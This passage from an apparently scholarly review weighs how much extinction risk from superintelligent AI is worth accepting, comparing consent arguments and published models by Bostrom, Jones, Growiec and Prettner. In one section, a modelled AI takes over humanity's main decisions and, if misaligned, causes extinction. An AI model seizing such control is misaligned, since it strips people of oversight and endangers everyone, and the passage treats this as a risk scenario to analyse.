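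With success worth 1,400 years for everyone, acting raises even this child's life expectancy at any risk below about 95%. At a risk of 94%, Frick's justification would still apply, since we could tell every person that the gamble was in their interest. Few people would think this a good enough reason to gamble with their lives without asking them. The justification seems more convincing in Frick's vaccine example because the children will all die if we do nothing, and somebody has to choose for them. In the extinction case, most of the people who might die are adults who can say what they want.

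### Individual vetoes and collective consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passenger whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's close relatives. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the AI model GPT-5, and notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people who would bear the risk.

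Five minutes is a trivial benefit, so the example doesn't show that people would refuse 20 years of life on similar terms. Häggström acknowledges that the possible benefits of AI are far greater, but he thinks that, on balance, the differences between the cases call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. A larger benefit doesn't remove the need to ask. A patient may refuse an operation that would clearly benefit her, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong her even if she recovered.

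If everyone could veto the risks that others impose on them, hardly anything would be permitted. Hansson describes a society of stalemates in which you can veto my driving and I can veto the coal fire that heats your house. Häggström accepts that an individual veto would also stop nearly every large engineering project and the technological progress that has made people richer. He reports Hansson's view that anything weaker than an individual veto should not be called informed consent, since individuals could not opt out.

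What people would agree to under fair conditions depends on how they would choose under risk, which is itself disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two accounts of people choosing a society without knowing their place in it. Rawls thought they would use maximin, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize expected utility. In the extinction case with safe refusal, maximin forbids any risk, while maximizing expected utility permits a risk of up to 33%. We can't use hypothetical consent to choose between these rules if we have to choose one first to know what people would consent to.

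Häggström proposes collective consent through democracy instead. He calls for elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed, and says that neither condition is met at present. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay responding partly to Bostrom's paper on timing, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

A vote would be a great improvement on letting one company decide, but a majority could still impose a risk on everyone else. If the risk of death is 25% and success adds 20 years of life, anybody with fewer than 60 years left gains life expectancy, which includes nearly every adult in the world. If they all voted for their own life expectancy, they would approve the action by a large majority, although it would lower the life expectancy of young children, who can't vote. Voters care about their children, so they might not vote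 this way, but the outcome would still depend on how much they cared. A fair procedure would need some way of representing the people with the most to lose.

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) lists other criteria that philosophers have proposed for imposing risks. Two of them help separate the size of the risk from the question of who decides. One requires that we be able to reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. Extinction fails this test no matter who chose it or how popular the choice was. The other requires that the risk not give anyone arbitrary power over other people's safe options. A company acting alone fails this test even if its gamble is a good one, but a worldwide vote with real safeguards might pass.

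### Who decides on the operation

Bostrom's comparison with a dangerous operation leaves open who may choose to operate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and calls this a sign of a shockingly elitist mindset. He also suspects that most people, asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question mad. This is his guess, not a survey result, so it is weak evidence about what people would accept.

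The surgery analogy is a good reminder that refusing is dangerous too. But in ordinary surgery the patient decides, and she can seek a second opinion, wait for a better surgeon or go home. With superintelligence, a small group would impose the risk on eight billion people at once, including people who had refused and people who feel well and expect to live several more decades.

Bostrom can reply that refusing the gamble also affects people who haven't agreed to refuse it. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would gladly take the gamble. If a government forbids it, they lose their only chance of a much longer life because other people are more cautious or have more time to wait. Häggström's demand for consent doesn't remove this loss. However, the two sides are not quite in the same position, because a person's claim to decide about her own life doesn't extend to other people's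 lives. We generally let a dying patient try an experimental drug, but we would not let her take one that had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the hospital.

Häggström also complains, less convincingly, that considering only existing people and leaving future generations for later work gives Bostrom a way to disown the reckless policies that readers may draw from his results. Scholars often study one consideration at a time, and Bostrom is open about this restriction. Treating his break-even probabilities as permission to act would be a mistake, but calculating whether a gamble benefits people can be useful even if the calculation does not address who may take the gamble, since a voter deciding whether to consent would want to know the result.

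### Risking other people's extreme suffering

Some of those who might be harmed could never give consent. Knutsson lists several features that make imposing a risk harder to justify: the possible harm is great, the person exposed has not agreed, someone else stands to benefit, and the beneficiary decides. An old hermit who swims alone for pleasure risks great harm, but only to himself and for his own benefit. Knutsson thinks exposing others to risk is especially problematic when the danger is extreme suffering and the purpose is a pure benefit.

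Additional centuries of pleasure for people who are already happy would be closer to a pure benefit than twenty more years of life without disease, which would also reduce pain and bereavement. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 100 successes leads to a future of terrible suffering, and that the victims are digital minds created later. They would have no say in the decision and might get nothing from it. Enough years of happiness for others could outweigh their suffering in a calculation of total value, but Knutsson would still object.

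Taken strictly, this objection might also count against having children, since any child may suffer terribly and none can agree to be born. Knutsson can avoid this conclusion because he describes a moral hurdle, not an absolute prohibition. Parents usually have reason to expect that their child will be glad to be alive, and they can do much to protect it. People who create minds for their own purposes, with no way of protecting them, would find the hurdle much harder to clear. They could not clear it by holding a worldwide vote first, because the possible victims would not yet exist.

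## Calculated limits on extinction risk from superintelligent AI

Several writers have calculated the highest risk of extinction worth taking to get superintelligent AI. Their limits range from about 1 in 100,000 to 97%. The writers don't all address the same question, and most of the spread comes from a few assumptions about what success would bring and how much it would be worth.

### Launching now or never

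Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and considers only people alive now. The numerical case uses the simplest version of his calculation, which puts the limit at 33% if success means 60 years of life and at 97% if it means 1,400. His general version uses yearly death rates and lets the quality of life change too. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and m₀ be the quality of life and the death rate without superintelligence, and q₁ and m₁ the same after a successful launch. Refusing is then worth q₀/m₀ and success q₁/m₁, so launching is better when the chance of extinction x satisfies

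x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀).

| Quality of a year after success | Limit, success = 60 years | Limit, success = 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as now | none: refuse at any risk | 94% |
| The same as now | 33% | 97% |
| Twice as good | 67% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93% | 99.7% |

Quality of life matters a great deal for the smaller gain but hardly at all for the larger one, because 1,400 years at half the quality still greatly outweigh 40 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

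The 97% limit also depends on counting a year in the distant future as fully as next year. Bostrom's models of delay, covered in a later section, include a discount rate with a medium value of 3% a year. Applying that rate to the choice between now and never adds 0.03 to both death rates in the formula. With quality unchanged, the limit falls from 97% to 44%, and in the 60-year case from 33% to 15%. The limits fall because, at 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years add very little value.

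Letting each additional year add less value than the one before has a smaller effect. Bostrom uses a typical curvature from health economics, which makes the value of a life roughly proportional to its length to the power 0.74. For known lifespans, this gives limits of 93% and 26%.

Bostrom labels his figures "acceptable AI-risk", but he states that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. The figures concern extinction only. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, might leave some people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, plausibly as high as 100%. This inference is doubtful because it requires the survivors of a misaligned AI to live about as long and as well as people would with an aligned one.

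### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk we should accept in return for getting rich. In his first model, an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. We choose how long to run it, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

To compare wealth with survival, Jones uses the sums people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. For Americans these put a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the roughly $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. It brings a gain of 10%, so we should go on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when

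value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

With these figures, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and at 3 a quarter as much.

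| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The one-in-three limit under logarithmic utility is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, a year of AI does harm equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and still adds only 10%, so we should never switch it on at any curvature in the table. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

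He also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If the curvature is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the average American would refuse to run the AI. But for someone with half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption instead of six. That person would want to run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Most people in the world consume less than the average American, so a limit based on American figures may be lower than one based on the world's population.

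The first model has no growth without AI, which makes refusing AI look worse than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In the case closest to logarithmic utility, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%. Houlden also spreads the risk over the years instead of imposing it all at once, so ordinary growth may not account for the whole drop. With a more curved utility function or faster AI-driven growth, the change is usually modest.

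Jones's second model already includes 2% growth without AI. Here we either adopt the AI permanently or never do, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. The limit is

p* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if it succeeds),

where welfare is the discounted sum of the well-being of everyone alive at each time. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and an AI that makes consumption infinite at once.

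| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because well-being has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer life makes a much greater difference. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk come "in the same units", since both concern how long people live. The discount rate and the death rate add up to 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it, so if we ignore consumption, the limit is about 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Extra wealth accounts for the few remaining percentage points.

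### When almost no risk is tolerable

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower limits. They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They argue that the economy will grow much faster only if such an AI also takes over the main decisions, since slow human decision-making would hold it back. In their model, an AI with the right goals brings growth of up to 40% a year after a takeover, while a misaligned one causes extinction immediately. Without a takeover, the economy grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. The limit on the chance of misalignment has the same form as in Jones's second model, but success brings only wealth, not longer lives.

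The preferred case in the paper has a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover, which gives a limit on extinction risk of 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both give 0.28%.) The limit is about 1 in 90,000 at a curvature of 2 and 45% at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.7, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the benefits of growth are infinite even after discounting.

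These results depend heavily on Growiec and Prettner's assumption that death has zero utility and that life becomes worth living at a subsistence level of consumption. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This is close to an American's yearly consumption in dollars, so the subsistence level seems to be about one dollar a year. If the curvature of utility is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for an average American. At a curvature of 2 it is worth almost $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

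We can repeat the calculation with Jones's value for a year of life and leave everything else unchanged.

| Curvature | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Limit if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Stronger curvature still lowers the limit a great deal, but it no longer implies that almost no risk is tolerable. Someone could defend the original figures by arguing that the sums people pay to avoid small risks to themselves greatly understate how bad it would be to lose everyone. That is a serious argument, but it would have to be made explicitly, and it would apply at every curvature.

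Faster growth raises the limit. At a curvature of 1 and a discount rate of 3%, the limit is 9% if the AI brings 5% growth and 53% if it brings 40% growth. At a curvature of 1.5, the limit rises only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but their figures show this only when the curvature is low. With 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the limit from 34% to 88% at a curvature of 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% at a curvature of 1.5. At a curvature of 1, well-being has no ceiling, so the gap in well-being between the rich future and the ordinary one keeps growing, and caring more about the distant future strengthens the case for the gamble. At 1.5, well-being has a ceiling, and ordinary growth eventually brings people close to it too, so in the long run the gamble puts much at risk for little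 gain.

A planner who would accept a large risk may also give up a great deal to remove a smaller one. At a curvature of 1, the planner who would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than do without the AI would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude from such figures that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. This conclusion is more robust than their low limits on acceptable risk, because it doesn't depend on the stronger curvature that produces those limits.

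The results for delayed extinction are harder to believe. At a curvature of 1, the same planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after the takeover in exchange for the growth in between. Few people would accept this on humanity's behalf. The planner does so partly because a 3% discount rate gives little weight to everything after the first few decades.

### Tracing the differences

Some people propose a limit without deriving it from a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He has said his own might be as high as 2%. His reason is curiosity, which does not depend on gaining longer life or greater wealth.

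The same percentage limit can reflect a mild interest in knowledge or a very strong one, depending on how many future life-years a person counts. If someone with 40 years left cared only about years of life and these answers, a 2% limit would imply that they valued the answers as much as about ten months of life. If they also counted 960 life-years of later generations for each living person, the same limit would imply a value of about 20 years.

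The table puts the main results side by side.

| Calculation | What success brings | Limit | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | How far medicine extends life (factual) |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | Distant years count fully (normative) |
| Jones, first model, curvature 1 | 55 times the consumption | 33% | Great wealth keeps its value (mixed) |
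| Houlden, curvature close to 1 | 15 years of fast growth | 14% | Growth continues without AI (factual) |
| Jones, second model, curvature 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% | Great wealth soon loses its value (mixed) |
| Jones, second model, curvature 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | AI lengthens lives (factual) |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% | Life is worth vastly more than wealth (mixed) |
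| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 2 | 30% growth | 0.001% | The same (mixed) |
| Aaronson | Answers to the greatest questions | 2% | The worth of knowledge (normative) |

Bostrom and Jones both arrive at a limit of 33% by coincidence. Bostrom's figure is for 20 extra years of life with no change in wealth, and Jones's is for a huge increase in wealth with no extra years.

Curvature is a mixed assumption. Economists can study how people trade off money, time and risk in their own lives, and Growiec and Prettner choose their range from such studies. But as they admit, those studies don't show how much extinction risk a government should accept in exchange for wealth. In their model, one number determines both how evenly people like to spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and they see no obvious reason why the two should be linked.

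### Future people

Bostrom's limits leave out future generations. As an earlier section showed, adding 960 life-years per living person lowers his limit from 33% to 2%, and counting a larger future lowers it much further if refusing the risk is safe. This omission is a decisive objection for anyone who accepts the total view.

Jones's limits can be high even though he counts future people, because success in his models benefits every later generation as well as ours. At a curvature of 2, with infinite consumption and hardly any discounting of the future, the limit is 3% if AI brings only wealth and 91% if it also halves the death rate. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling every lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian who doesn't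 discount should accept a risk of up to 50%.

The limit then depends on whether refusing would deprive later generations of longer lives permanently or only for a while. If people would eventually have found another way to live for 200 years, acting now benefits only the generations that would have missed out, whereas extinction would still prevent all the generations after them from existing. The 91% limit therefore relies on the factual assumption that humanity will never achieve through ordinary research what AI could achieve now, which seems very strong.

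### Other routes to longer life

The same problem affects existing people on a smaller scale. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, the death rate stays constant without superintelligence, but medicine may improve anyway. If ordinary progress raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 55, the limit in the 60-year case would fall from 33% to 5/60, or about 8%.

In the 1,400-year case, the limit depends on the chance that researchers will learn to stop ageing without superintelligence, in time for everyone now alive. If that chance is 20%, refusing is worth 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40 = 312 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 78%. If it is 50%, the limit falls to 49%.

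Bostrom grants that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait, and he thinks such a treatment is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. He could add that many of the old and sick would die before the treatment arrived, which is a fair point for those people but doesn't justify leaving it out of the average.

### What people want besides years

A calculation in life-years can also misrepresent the preferences of the people it is meant to benefit. Many want their children to outlive them and the world to go on, or want to live in a society they understand. Others do not want to live for centuries.

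We can add some of these preferences to Bostrom's formula, as in the earlier example of giving up ten years of life so that the world could go on. In the 1,400-year case, this lowers the limit only from 97% to 96%. To bring it down to 10%, someone would have to value the world's survival at 12,200 years of their own life, which sounds absurd. Yet plenty of people would refuse to risk the world for any number of extra years. They reject the idea that more years for themselves could make up for the end of everything else, so adding a large number to the formula doesn't capture their view.

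Doubts about the value of a very long life have a larger effect. Bostrom considers the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The typical person in the numerical case is about 30 and has 40 years left, so they can expect to reach 70 even if they refuse the gamble. On this view, longer life would mainly benefit people who would otherwise die early, and most of the reason to accept the gamble would have to be better health and happiness.

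Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people past 70 still want to live, even in poor health, but weaker evidence about whether a thousand further years would be worth 25 times as much as another 40.

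### If rivals build it anyway

So far, refusing has meant that nobody builds the system. A company or a government may reply that its own refusal would merely leave the work to a competitor. Suppose a rival would then go ahead with probability k, at a risk of extinction r, and would bring the same benefits if it succeeded. If p₀ is the limit when refusal really does stop the project, the new limit is

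p* = kr + (1 − k)p₀.

The limit is therefore a weighted average of the rival's risk and the original limit. If a rival is certain to go ahead, then on any valuation that ranks success above extinction, we should go ahead whenever our risk is lower than the rival's. The table shows the result when a rival has a 90% chance of going ahead, with a 20% risk of extinction if it does.

| Valuation | Refusal stops the project | A rival probably goes ahead |
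|---|---|---|
| Existing people, success = 1,400 years | 97% | 28% |
| Existing people, success = 60 years | 33% | 21% |
| The same, with 125 million life-years of later generations | practically 0% | 18% |

If a rival is likely to build superintelligent AI anyway, people with different values disagree much less about how much extinction risk to accept. The presence of the rival can raise or lower that limit. People who care only about their own lifespan accept less risk, because they have a good chance of getting the same benefits even if they refuse now.

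This argument is sound for a developer that can't influence its rivals, but it's easy to misuse. Each of several companies could cite the others as its reason for going ahead, although all of them might stop if they had an agreement they could trust. Governments that could reach such an agreement can partly choose k. The formula also assumes that acting first keeps the rival from adding its own risk. If the rival goes ahead later, the risks accumulate, as the next section discusses.

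Bostrom warns that attempts to stop development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to secret military programmes, or a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. These possibilities are reasons to estimate k and r carefully, but they don't show that either is high.

### Comparing the limits with estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the risk vary almost as widely as the limits. Growiec and Prettner collect figures for "p(doom)", a popular term for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The figures range from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. The figure is 0.38% for a group of forecasters with strong track records, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Most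 of these estimates come from interviews and public remarks, and the people were not all answering the same question.

Surveys at least ask many people the same question, but the answers can depend on how it is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked other participants how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its answers should have been lower.

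The wording also covers outcomes that the limits don't, such as permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive for a full lifespan. It might then count for little in Bostrom's calculation, while someone who cares about humanity's long future might consider it nearly as bad as extinction. People with different values therefore need different forecasts rather than a single p(doom).

A further trap is that most estimates include the chance that nobody builds the system. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Growiec and Prettner, the average forecast in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI needs to know the risk if they build it, which could be much higher. (Forecasters also have little reason to predict extinction, since nobody would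 be left to reward them for getting it right.)

Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: the AI arrives, it takes over, it is misaligned from the start, or it is aligned at first but later goes wrong and can't be corrected. If each has a probability of 50%, given the steps before it, the overall risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 19%.

This is below Bostrom's 33% limit. But if we know that the AI will arrive, the risk is 37.5%, which is above the limit. The same beliefs can thus seem to support either choice, depending on which figure someone compares with the limit.

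### What a better forecast could settle

Every calculation in the table of results favours building the system if the risk of extinction is known to be below 1 in 100,000, and refusing if it is known to be above 97%. Most current estimates lie between these limits, where the calculations disagree.

A better estimate of the risk can still settle the decision for someone who has chosen one evaluation. A person whose limit is 5% should accept if the risk is 0.38% and refuse if it is 20%. Other forecasts may matter just as much. In Jones's second model with a curvature of 2, a 10% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth but acceptable if it also halves the death rate. Someone who already believed the risk was about 10% would therefore benefit more from a good forecast of medical progress than from a more precise estimate of the risk. Evidence about whether rivals would go ahead could be equally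 useful to a company deciding whether to stop.

None of this would settle a disagreement between two people who both think that the risk is 10%, that refusing is safe, and that success would give everyone 60 years of life instead of 40. If one of them counts only people now alive, the highest risk he should take is 33%, so he should accept. If the other also counts 960 life-years of later generations for each living person, her limit is 2%, so she should refuse.

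## Whether a very small chance of extinction can be accepted or ignored

Setting a fixed limit on the chance of extinction would be much simpler than doing a separate calculation for every valuation and every project. If everyone agreed that a chance below the limit was too small to matter, people who disagree about the value of longer lives or of future generations could still approve the same projects.

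Some chances seem too small to matter. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal accident, because crossing any street is far more dangerous. He thinks crossing a street also has a greater than 10^-30 chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not oppose releasing an AI model because of a 10^-30 chance that it would end civilization.

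A one-in-a-million risk is much harder to judge. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Yet the same risk shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by only about 21 minutes, and 20 extra years would outweigh that many times over. If we also count 125 million life-years of later generations for each living person, the expected loss is 125 life-years per person, far more than the action would add. Häggström takes the 8,000 expected deaths seriously but won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. He distrusts calculations that multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

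### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with such calculations. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

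Suppose each ticket in a series offers a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Any theory of how good prospects are must rank these tickets in one of three unattractive ways. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it, but does not rank the last above the first.

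Maximizing expected value on the total view is reckless, because there is no limit to how much value additional good lives can contribute. With a large enough future, we would have to reject a cure for every disease if it added a 10^-30 chance of extinction, and accept a terrible burden if it removed such a chance. Our decisions would then depend on differences in probability that nobody can estimate.

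One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable the world can be, but then the importance of helping people here depends on how close the world already is to that limit. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. A lower limit on value has even stranger results. In an example from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a coin toss creates a large number of miserable lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. With such a limit, if the number of miserable lives is already huge, adding one more lollipop on tails could outweigh adding vastly more misery on heads.

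Beckstead and Thomas also give a step-by-step argument against timidity. They start with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the plan so that, if it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems a clear improvement, since at worst it saves one person fewer. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves no one. If each step is an improvement, the last plan is better than the first, but a timid theory can imply that it isn't.

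*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that we needn't choose among these options, because people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it gives bad results. This is a reasonable response to the devil's offers, but it is less helpful for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, because whoever decides whether to accept that risk still needs some way to tell when a risk is too high.

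### Ignoring risks below a cut-off

Another proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Kosonen reports several suggested cut-offs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion.

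Buffon's and Condorcet's figures are based on risks that one man would ignore for himself. If we applied them to extinction, we could ignore up to 800,000 expected deaths using Buffon's figure and 55,000 using Condorcet's. Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion avoids this, but it still allows a reckless choice whenever the probability is slightly higher.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. If we divide this risk into a thousand equally likely ways it could happen, each has a chance of 1 in 100 million, and we could ignore them all. We could ignore good outcomes in the same way, since every detailed description of tomorrow is very improbable.

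Beckstead and Thomas consider a version called tail discounting, which avoids this problem. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. If we consider every form of extinction equally bad, extinction counts as a single outcome however the scenarios are divided. But we could ignore it only if its total probability, from every cause, were small enough to fall entirely within the ignored worst end. If extinction already has a 10% chance from other causes, it is too probable for that, so a further one-in-a-billion chance counts in full.

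Someone could instead ignore improbable events, such as the failure of a particular machine. But many people may each ignore a small probability when the combined probability is large. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would almost certainly succeed, but if every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires. The operators could consider their combined chance instead. What each ought to do would then depend on how many other systems there are, including ones they can't influence.

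Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off can also lead people to change their minds in predictable ways. Suppose your cut-off is one in a million, and you are offered a dollar to sign a contract for an experiment with a 2 in a million chance of causing extinction. The experiment will take place only if an unrelated event with a probability of 1 in 4 occurs first. The overall chance of extinction is 1 in 2 million, so you ignore it and sign. If the event occurs, the risk rises above your cut-off, and you would pay a great deal to cancel a contract you could have refused for free. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited through series of trades, and that this makes the approach much less plausible.

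Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more limited proposal. It distinguishes low objective chances, like those in a lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world works, and would let us ignore only the second kind. This seems more reasonable than ignoring both, but it gives no reason to ignore a small risk in the numerical case if p is a known chance. It would apply more naturally to speculative dangers, but those are also the ones whose probability we are most likely to misjudge.

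### If the future has no expected value

Expected value may be undefined even if we count every probability, however small. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) begins with a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff grows with the number of tosses and alternates between a gain and a loss. The possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Adding these terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no particular expected value.

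Wilkinson argues that the future may resemble this game. People might spread to places so far apart that a disaster in one could never reach the others, and new settlements might appear at least as fast as old ones died out. The future could then become enormously large, and either happy or miserable. In a simplified model that Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, futures twice as large are only about 1.4 times less likely, so each doubling contributes about 1.4 times as much to the expected value as the one before. Although every possible future has finite value, the contributions of the good futures add up to infinity and those of the bad ones to minus infinity, so the total expected value is undefined.

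If a model leaves the expected value of every option undefined, anyone who holds the total view and judges options by expected value alone can never call one option better than another. They couldn't, for example, prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to a 50% risk. Doubting the model doesn't remove the problem, because even a small probability that it is correct leaves the overall expected value undefined.

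Wilkinson considers this result absurd and argues that a stronger rule for comparing prospects may avoid it without giving up impartiality or neutrality about risk. The problem also disappears if we ignore the extreme ends of the distribution, which is an argument for a cut-off. On a person-affecting view, the problem doesn't arise if there is a limit to how long people now alive could live.

### Igniting the atmosphere

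Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen nuclei to sustain a spreading chain reaction. They gave no probability. They conceded that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than their analysis covered, and recommended further work.

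A number appeared later, in an interview published in 1959. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. The calculation had supposedly come out slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, who called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up.

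The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate, but it may be the risk Compton considered acceptable to obtain the bomb during a world war. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found no sign that the interview caused any controversy.

### The collider and the search for a limit

Kent mainly discusses the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Two groups of physicists replied that similar collisions happen in nature, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. One group calculated that the chance of sudden catastrophe over ten years was below 2 × 10^-8, or 1 in 50 million.

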